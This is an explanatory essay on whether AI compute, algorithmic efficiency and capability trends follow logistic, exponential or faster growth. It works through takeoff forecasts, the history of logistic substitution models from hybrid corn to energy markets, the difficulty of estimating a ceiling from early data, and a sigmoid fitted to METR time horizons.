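# Do AI compute and efficiency trends follow logistic curves, and what does that mean for takeoff forecasts?

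## What is growing, and why the shape of the curve matters

AI forecasts rely heavily on extrapolation. A forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily for years, such as the computing power that goes into the largest AI models, and extends the trend to estimate when models should reach some ability. That date depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Very capable systems may be a few years away if growth continues at its present rate or speeds up. But if growth follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially and then flattens at a ceiling, they may come much later, or this growth may never be enough to produce them.

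### The inputs and how they multiply

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text or completes tasks well. The model's training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the strongest of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020.

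Training compute is the money a developer spends on a training run multiplied by the hardware's price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Together, these give growth of 5.2× a year, close to the rate for training compute, though the periods don't quite match. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, a pace of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

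The remaining input is algorithmic efficiency. Better methods and better data let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute: an innovation shifts the whole curve to the left by some factor. If the factor is 3, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or train a new model as if the compute budget had tripled. That "as if" budget is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes out the full product:

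effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Effective compute can keep growing exponentially after one of its inputs levels off. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, then at the rates above effective compute grows by 3.5 × 1.49 × 3, or about 16× a year. That is 0.54 + 0.17 + 0.48 = 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 245 over two years. If spending, the fastest-growing input, stopped growing while the other two continued, the rate would fall by just under half, to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and effective compute would still grow about 4.5× a year.

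This arithmetic is simplified. The 3× is one of several published estimates, and the best guess in the Epoch AI essay is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The factors also aren't independent. The essay cites experiments in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design, the LSTM, was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations like this, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Where they matter, part of the measured efficiency gain appears only because compute grew. A freeze on spending would therefore probably slow efficiency gains too, which makes 4.5× a generous estimate.

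These are all inputs, but forecasters also extrapolate measures of what models can do, and those can have quite different shapes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to track the frontier, has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, while compute has grown exponentially. Pretraining loss, which falls as models improve, measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A percentage score on a test has to level off at 100, however much models improve. The time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, has no such built-in maximum. Asking whether "AI progress" is logistic therefore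 makes little sense without naming the quantity.

### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. Logistic growth starts almost identically, but its percentage growth rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling, and has halved by the time the quantity reaches half that ceiling. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and hyperbolic growth is the extreme case. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually stop holding.

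Here are three invented series that all start at 1 and roughly double in the first year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100. In the faster-than-exponential one, the number of doublings per year rises by 0.25 each year.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 45 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 861 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 | 32,768 |

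On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, all three start out nearly flat and then climb steeply. The logistic series becomes recognizable only later, when it levels off into an S. The other two both look like hockey sticks and are hard to tell apart by eye.

The three kinds of growth are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward. Logistic growth starts as a straight line and then flattens until it is level, without the lower bend of the S. The logistic and exponential series are still hard to distinguish in the early years, differing by only 3% in year 2, but by year 8 they differ by a factor of three and a half.

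The choice of curve shape can outweigh every other assumption in a forecast. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, has 33 parameters, one of which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, writes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter alone could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the model's builders write that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential. They have added other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers.

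### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. Takeoff speed describes how long AI will take to get from one stated capability to a much higher one. People often use "fast" for both, which can cause confusion.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives a median year of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%, and his median for that period is about three years. The 2043 estimate is outdated because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than the model assumed, but the method still shows clearly what a takeoff forecast consists of. Davidson estimates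 a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train the 20% system, and his best guess is four orders of magnitude. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which averages 0.5 orders of magnitude a year if AI doesn't help with the research, so takeoff would last eight years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy shortens that to five years, and averaging over the uncertainty in the inputs brings the median down to about three.

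Other writers measure takeoff between different points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, a stretch that Davidson expects to take less than a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) can measure from an "automated coder", an AI that replaces a leading company's whole coding staff, to an AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually everything. Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the project, gave a 30% chance that this takes under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three. Those odds are for how long the transition takes, whenever it starts. The forecasts of dates are separate and have since changed a good deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown.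 Three months earlier, the most bullish of these forecasters had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The two quantities are related, though. In a summary of his report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson lowers the median compute needed for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, counted with 2020 algorithms. AGI then comes sooner, and the chance that takeoff lasts under three years rises from 50% to about 70%. If AGI needs less compute, the gap between the 20% system and AGI can't be very wide, and developers can still bring in many more of the world's chips while they cross it. But if compute growth hits a ceiling just after the 20% system arrives, that system's date doesn't change, while the takeoff that follows stretches out for years.

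### What the two sides disagree about

The simplest case against rapid takeoff starts from the fact that exponential growth ends. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will "quite soon" run into limits of compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and that this lowers the risk and leaves more time to adapt. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They presented this as a plausible alternative to the exponential and conceded that data alone can't rule out either.

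One can also doubt rapid takeoff without predicting a plateau. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. He doubts rapid takeoff because he calculates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

The other side accepts that growth will end. Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is true but doesn't help predict when growth will slow. The people who forecast fast takeoffs have mostly put limits into their models already. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in inputs will slow in the near future as chip production, investment or energy runs short, and its simulated intelligence explosion levels off at the limits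 of intelligence. Since these forecasters already expect growth to end, an objector has to argue that the ceiling is lower, or closer, than they assume.

Recent evidence has mostly gone against those who expected an early slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone outside the AI companies had expected too little progress. METR's latest estimate, which Lifland and colleagues build on, is that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. On a logarithmic axis, this acceleration bends the trend upward, whereas a logistic curve bends downward. But a trend can bend upward this year and still hit a ceiling in three years, so we can't infer where the ceiling is from this evidence.

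Much of the argument goes in circles because people slide between three questions:

1. Must growth end?
2. Can the data show where it ends?
3. Does that point lie below the capability the forecast is about?

Few people dispute that growth in AI compute spending must end. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year. At that rate, $40 billion would become more than $160 trillion in six years, which is more than the world's annual output. But this calculation doesn't show whether growth will end at $100 billion or at $2 trillion, which matters a great deal for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

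Suppose we knew that effective compute could grow by exactly three more orders of magnitude after the 20% system and then stop. If the gap between that system and AGI is four orders of magnitude, which is Davidson's best guess, scaling would stop short of AGI. But his plausible range for the gap runs from about one order of magnitude to about eight. If the gap is two, developers would reach AGI with a factor of ten to spare, and the limit would not affect the forecast.

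## The logistic and substitution models

The logistic curve comes from one assumption, which is that the percentage growth rate of a quantity N falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling K it has already reached:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the amount N gains per unit of time. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and N grows at nearly the full rate r. When N reaches the ceiling K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (Elitzur, 2022) illustrates this with apple seeds arriving on a bare island. The first trees multiply at a rate that depends on the soil and climate, and later ones multiply more slowly because the trees crowd each other.

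To get the curve itself, put everything involving N on one side:

dN / [N(1 − N/K)] = r dt

The left side splits into dN/N + dN/(K − N), and integrating both sides gives

ln(N/(K − N)) = r(t − t0)

The constant t0 is the time at which N is half of K, because the logarithm is zero there. Solving for N gives the usual form:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K sets the curve's height, r sets its steepness, and t0 shifts it earlier or later. The logistic series tabulated earlier, which starts at 1 and levels off at 100, has r = 0.69 a year and t0 = 6.6 years. Absolute growth peaks at t0, where it equals rK/4, or about 17 units a year in that series.

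The curve is also symmetric, so the climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50% to 90%. This is a strong assumption. It means that anyone who fits a logistic and concludes that growth has just peaked must also conclude that the ceiling is twice the present level.

### From populations to hybrid corn

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic function in 1838, and the American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the 1920s and used it for human populations. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) trace how its use then spread to bacterial cultures and chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In a dish of bacteria, the ceiling is easy to see because the food runs out.

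The economist Zvi Griliches brought the logistic curve to technology in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted logistics to the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed, by state and district. He reduced a large body of data to three numbers per area, which he called the origin, the slope and the ceiling. The curves fitted very closely, with an R-squared (the fraction of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.98 or higher, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Hybrid corn*.

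Griliches was more interested in why the three numbers differed. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their profits.

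Profit also explained much of the variation in the ceilings. Adoption ended up close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, because hybrid seed didn't pay on their poorer, drier land. Griliches warned that better hybrids would change these ceilings.

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. Imitation leads to a logistic curve because the number of new adopters depends on both the fraction of firms that have adopted a technique and can be copied, f, and the fraction that have not yet adopted it, 1 − f. The product f(1 − f), multiplied by a rate constant, is the right-hand side of the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Mansfield found that techniques spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when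 they needed a large initial investment.

### Fisher and Pry's straight line

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned all this into a forecasting tool that needs little more than a ruler. They made three assumptions:

1. The old and new technologies meet the same need, so their market shares add up to 100%.
2. Once the new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it goes on to take the rest.
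3. The percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share the old one still holds.

If f is the new technology's share, the third assumption is

(1/f) df/dt = b(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with N = f, K = 1 and r = b. Since nobody has to estimate the ceiling, only b and t0 remain, and the integrated form from above becomes

ln(f/(1 − f)) = b(t − t0)

The ratio f/(1 − f) is the new technology's sales divided by the old one's. It is 1/9 at a share of 10%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. On a logarithmic axis, the ratio follows a straight line with slope b, which a forecaster can extend by hand.

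Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a substitution by its "takeover time", the time from 10% to 90%. In that time the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the takeover time is ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b.

Suppose a new technology has 2% of a market in year 0 and 5% in year 2. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 in year 0 and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 in year 2. It rises by 0.95 in two years, so b is about 0.47 a year. The share reaches one half when the logarithm reaches zero, after 3.89/0.47, or about 8 years. The takeover time is 4.4/0.47, or about 9 years. This forecast rests on only two data points and is sensitive to them. If the share in year 2 were 4% instead of 5%, the halfway date would move from year 8 to year 11.

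Fisher and Pry fitted 17 substitutions. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their results, and these six show the range:

| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% share | b (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 0.08 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 | 0.08 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 0.10 |
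| Plastics for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 0.27 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 0.42 |
| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | 0.53 |

When Fisher and Pry rescaled time by each data set's takeover time, all 17 data sets fell close to a single curve. The main outlier was synthetic rubber, which deviated from its line during the Second World War, when governments put great effort into producing it. Peterka writes that the straight line held "with extraordinary precision".

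This result is impressive, but it comes mostly from technologies that won. Peterka notes that a newcomer with a negative b dies out even if it starts with a foothold, and gives the airship as an example. A collection of successful substitutions can't test the second assumption, that a technology with a few percent of the market will go on to take the rest.

The entry for cars is a better test because its midpoint, when plastic would reach a 50% share, was ten years after Fisher and Pry published. On their curve, the plastic share was only about 5% in 1970, so nearly the whole S-curve was extrapolation. The forecast was wrong, since manufacturers still build cars mostly out of metal.

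### Several competitors at once

Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for the energy market. Fisher and Pry's equation doesn't cover this case, because market shares must add up to 100%, and three or more independent logistic curves generally don't.

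Marchetti and Nakicenovic got around this by having new energy sources grow logistically, old ones decline logistically, and the oldest source that is still growing take the remaining share of the market. That source's share rises, peaks and eventually declines logistically, and the next oldest source then takes the remainder. Under these rules a source usually peaks before it has the whole market, and historically the peaks came at about 60 to 70%.

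They ran about 300 cases, covering the world, individual countries and parts of the energy system such as electric utilities, and found a consistently good fit. In the most striking test, reported in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978), they estimated the curves for the whole world from 1900 to 1920 data alone and compared them with what happened later. The largest error, for natural gas, was about 7% after fifty years that included a depression and a world war. Fifty years is a shorter horizon than it sounds, though, because a new energy source took about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market.

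The two researchers acknowledged that the method can't predict when a new technology will appear and is unreliable early on. New technologies often start fast on what the researchers called an "investment in faith", then slow down at around 2 or 3% of the market, once they have to cover their own costs. The readings in the worked example above, at 2% and 5%, fall right around this slowdown.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecasts had mixed results. They expected coal to fade relatively quickly, but it still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy. Their forecast of a 6% share for nuclear power in 2000 was close, but they based it on the plants that countries were building or planning, because nuclear power had too little history to fit a curve. *Technology substitution in the energy market* revisited the method and found that energy data from different countries had scattered further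 from the logistic curve in recent decades.

### Why should a share follow a logistic?

A good fit to the past doesn't explain why the pattern should continue. In the preface to *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* (Spinrad, 1980), Wolf Häfele, who led IIASA's energy programme, accepted that substitution curves matched experience very well. But he wrote that nobody could argue rigorously that future substitutions would follow them, because "a theoretical basis for these rules was lacking".

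Peterka had proposed one, starting from how producers pay for growth. Suppose each technology has to finance its own expansion. Its output is P, the market price is p, its cost per unit is c, and it takes α of capital to add one unit of yearly output. The money spent on expansion then equals the money earned:

α dP/dt = P(p − c)

Dividing by αP gives the technology's percentage growth rate, (p − c)/α. If the old and new technologies sell at the same price and need the same capital per unit, subtracting one growth rate from the other makes the price disappear:

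d/dt ln(P_new/P_old) = (c_old − c_new)/α

The ratio of outputs is also the ratio of market shares, f/(1 − f), so if the right-hand side stays constant, this is Fisher and Pry's straight line. Here b is the new technology's cost advantage divided by the capital needed per unit of output. If the old technology costs 10 per unit, the new one costs 8, and a unit of yearly capacity costs 20, then b is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years.

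The derivation explains why market shares behave much more regularly than output. Booms, recessions and price swings affect both technologies at once, so they cancel out of the ratio. The derivation also extends to any number of competitors, and Peterka showed that small differences in capital needs don't change the result much.

But the cost advantage has to stay roughly constant for decades, at least on average. In their introduction to the theoretical volume of the IIASA study, *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Peterka and Fleck (1978) concede that this may be a weak point. They also present Fleck's alternative, in which a technology spreads through many small, unconnected decisions, much as flu spreads through contacts. This also produces a logistic curve, but a forecaster can't work out its parameters before the technology has started to spread.

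Spinrad objected that an industry funding all its own growth looks more like central planning than a market. He derived versions for market economies, where capital can flow in from elsewhere, and got equations of the same general form but with different speeds. These equations imply that market shares never change in an industry that isn't growing, which Spinrad didn't find plausible either.

These derivations make the logistic a reasonable default, but not a law, for market shares when one technology has a lasting advantage. In a retrospective, Griliches described time in his own logistic as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve treats adoption as a function of time and leaves out what people do to speed it up or slow it down. Wartime rubber shows how much those actions can matter.

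### Other S-curves

The logistic is only one of many S-curves, and they disagree about where the inflection point falls.

The Gompertz curve, which biologists often use to model plant and animal growth, replaces the logistic equation's (1 − N/K) term with ln(K/N), giving dN/dt = cN ln(K/N). Its absolute growth rate peaks at K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling, so growth slows down for much longer than it speeds up.

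The Bass curve describes a population in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative (at rate p) and others copy earlier adopters (at rate q): df/dt = (p + qf)(1 − f). Its inflection point is at 1/2 − p/(2q) of the ceiling, which is always below half. If p ≥ q, the curve has no inflection point.

The Richards curve adds a parameter ν (nu) that moves the inflection point: dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^ν). Growth is fastest when N reaches (1 + ν)^(−1/ν) of the ceiling K, which is 50% when ν is 1 and the curve is an ordinary logistic, and 58% when ν is 2.

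To see what this does to a forecast, take a quantity that has just reached 100, is growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and is exactly at its inflection point. Each curve then implies a different future:

| Curve | Inflection point, as % of ceiling | Implied ceiling | Years until 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards, ν = 2 | 58 | 173 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 50 | 200 | 3.7 |
| Bass, q = 10p | 45 | 222 | 4.7 |
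| Gompertz | 37 | 272 | 7.5 |

So even a forecaster who knew that growth had just peaked could be wrong about the remaining growth by a factor of more than two, because the Gompertz curve still has 172 units left while this Richards curve has 73.

Growth can also slow without approaching a ceiling. Elitzur describes a family of curves that start exponentially and keep slowing but never level off. The simplest one settles into linear growth. Suppose its percentage growth has halved from 60% to 30% a year by the time it reaches 100. A logistic with a ceiling of 200 could have the same level and growth rate at that point. Ten years later, the logistic is at almost 200 and the other curve is at about 530.

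Peterka and Fleck found their data too coarse to distinguish between the candidate curves and usually chose the logistic because it was simple. Simplicity is a sensible reason to use the logistic to describe the past, but it isn't evidence that growth is symmetric. Elitzur notes that the symmetric shape conflicts with much of the data even on the spread of innovations.

### Market shares and performance

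The choice of curve matters less for market shares because a share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong an estimate of the ceiling can be. The true ceiling can still be lower, such as 40% for Griliches's farmers in western Kansas. Performance measures, such as operations per second or operations per dollar, have no built-in maximum. There is presumably a physical limit, but it may be twice today's level or a million times higher.

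This breaks Fisher and Pry's method at the first step. To plot their straight line, a forecaster has to calculate N/(K − N), which requires knowing K. Take the same two readings as before, 2 in year 0 and 5 in year 2, but let them now be the speed of a machine instead of a percentage. Each guess about the ceiling gives a different date for reaching half of it:

| Assumed ceiling | b (per year) | Year when half the ceiling is reached |
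|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 19 |

With two readings, all four curves fit the data exactly. More readings would help, but not much while growth is still close to exponential. For the higher ceilings, b barely changes, and each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays the halfway point by another five years.

These models' explanations for slowing growth don't apply to chip performance either. In Fisher and Pry's model, growth slows because the old technology has less market left to lose. In Mansfield's, it slows because fewer firms are left to persuade, and in Peterka's, because market shares have to add up to 100%. Making a chip faster doesn't use up a fixed stock of speed. Someone who expects chip performance to follow a logistic needs a separate reason for it to slow, such as a physical limit or research that gets harder, and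 a reason why that obstacle would produce this particular curve.

In a market, only the share has a known ceiling. Peterka stresses that the model describes shares, not total production. If one type of chip took over all AI computing, its share would flatten at 100%, but the amount of computing could keep growing as fast as before.

Forecasters have long treated technological progress and adoption as separate problems. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, lists price-performance curves and substitution curves as different tools. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, excluded adoption studies from their review of methods for extrapolating technological progress. In all 25 studies they kept, the researchers tested their forecasts on data they had not used for fitting.

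That review does not single out S-curves as the best model. In one of the broader tests, Sood and colleagues compared methods on 25 technologies, including computer memory, displays and batteries, and held back the last five years of data. Their own model, "step and wait", beat the logistic, Gompertz, Bass and exponential curves. In a study of concrete skyscrapers, a model that linked height to progress in concrete did better than either a logistic or an exponential. For fuel cells, the Gompertz curve beat the logistic, though the researcher counted patents instead of measuring performance. These results don't easily support a general rule that performance follows either a logistic or an exponential.

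Most quantities in AI forecasts are measures of performance. Training compute, price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon all lack a known ceiling. When Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the time horizon, they therefore had to infer the ceiling from the same data as the curve's other parameters. Davidson's takeoff measure, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate, cannot exceed 100%, but in his model it depends on effective compute, which has no known ceiling.

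## Why a ceiling is hard to estimate before growth slows

A ceiling affects the data only by slowing growth, and early on that effect is tiny.

### Two ceilings, one early path

Two logistic series can both start at 1 and initially double every year, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
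| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but after three years the two series are only about 6% apart. By year 10 they differ by a factor of 10.

The general rule follows from the formula N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))). Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve follows the pure exponential E(t) = K exp(r(t − t0)). Dividing one by the other gives

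N/E = 1 − N/K

So the logistic falls short of its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, and if each measurement is off by 10%, nobody will see it. (The last column of the table starts at exactly 1, which makes the shortfalls there slightly smaller.)

When the series reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/K), has likewise fallen by only a tenth. A doubling time that started at 12 months is now just over 13, although the series can grow by at most another factor of ten.

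In practice the bend is harder to see than this, because the forecaster doesn't know the original growth rate either, and an exponential with a slightly lower rate accounts for most of the shortfall. For the series with a ceiling of 100, the exponential that best fits the readings from years 0 to 4 grows by 93% a year and comes within 2.3% of all five. By year 4, the series has reached 14% of its ceiling. The fitted exponential gives 744 for year 10, but the true value is 91.

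### How a 5% error changes the ceiling

With perfect data, three readings would be enough to find the ceiling. The reciprocal of a logistic, x = 1/N, falls exponentially towards 1/K, so for three equally spaced readings

1/K = (x1·x3 − x2²) / (x1 + x3 − 2·x2)

Applied to the series with a ceiling of 100, the formula gives 100, as it should. But suppose that the last of the three measurements is slightly wrong:

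| Error in last reading | Ceiling from years 0, 2 and 4 | Ceiling from years 0, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 42 | 85 |
| 5% too low | 60 | 92 |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 5% too high | 258 | 108 |
| 10% too high | none | 117 |

In year 4, a 5% error in one reading moves the estimated ceiling from 100 to either 60 or 258. If the reading is 10% too high, the formula gives a negative number, because growth then looks faster than exponential. The estimate is this sensitive because the numerator includes the difference between x1·x3 and x2². Early on, these are nearly equal (0.072 and 0.066 here), so a small percentage error in either one causes a large percentage error in the difference. By year 8, when the series has reached 72% of its ceiling, the same errors have little effect on the estimate.

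Errors in the estimated ceiling are also lopsided, because a ceiling can't be lower than the present level but can be arbitrarily high. A run of slightly low readings produces an estimate that looks precise and is not far above today's value, while a run of slightly high readings produces no finite estimate.

More readings help because errors average out. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the uncertainties in S-curve logistic fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how much. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. A logistic curve reaches its halfway point at the inflection, so the rule applies only once absolute growth has peaked. It also assumes that the process is logistic. If growth follows a Gompertz or another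 S-curve instead, fitting a logistic adds error beyond the 20%.

### How growth forecasts have turned out

Experience has not settled which curve to use. *Technological growth curves* (Young, 1993) fitted nine growth curves to many data sets and concluded that the choice should depend on the characteristics of the data. *Forecasting the diffusion of innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) reviewed such comparisons and likewise found that no single model is best for every process, though simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones. Most of this work is about the adoption of technologies rather than their performance.

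For technologies with no obvious ceiling, researchers have mostly tested exponentials. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, using earlier years to predict later ones. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, both formulas predict the same path.

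Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

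σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. With ten years of data and yearly shocks of 10%, a forecast is typically off by about 10% one year ahead and by a factor of about 1.6 ten years ahead. In a test on 53 technologies, with the later data held back, the predicted distribution of errors matched the actual one well.

These results support exponential extrapolation over the time spans tested. They provide little evidence about when an exponential trend will end, because a random walk with drift has no ceiling and its error bars don't account for one. The data also come only from technologies that lasted long enough to leave a price series.

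Forecasts that growth is about to level off have also failed repeatedly. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, cites the solar power projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Edition after edition projected that yearly installations would level off near their current rate, but they kept growing. Total capacity grows linearly when yearly installations are constant, so each edition in effect put the inflection point of solar capacity in the present. In the agency's defence, its main projections are scenarios built on existing and announced policies, and governments kept adding new ones.

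Alexander also cites the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that the fall in some countries' birth rates would soon slow. He picked these cases because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. His essay also includes a trend that did level off: the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since manufacturers no longer had a reason to build anything faster. In the failed cases, the forecasters were right that the trend had to slow but had no good evidence for the date they chose.

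### A sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons

AI has a live example in METR's time horizons, where researchers dated the inflection point and later models have since tested the date.

To measure a horizon, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and the researchers fit this curve to its results:

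p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, h is its time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the exponential is 1 and p is one half. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how success depends on task length, not growth over time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it reports that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

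METR estimates the growth trend separately, by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. For 2019 to 2025, the line implied that horizons doubled every seven months.

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic growth curve to the horizons themselves, using 15 of these models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. For the nearest models on either side of that date, METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3, from April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. A symmetric logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so this one implies a ceiling between three and four hours.

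They also fitted a model that multiplies a logistic for the base model's abilities by a term containing a second logistic, for what reasoning training adds. The base logistic has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The reasoning logistic has its own on 6 June 2026, four months after they published. The model predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough of the same size arrives.

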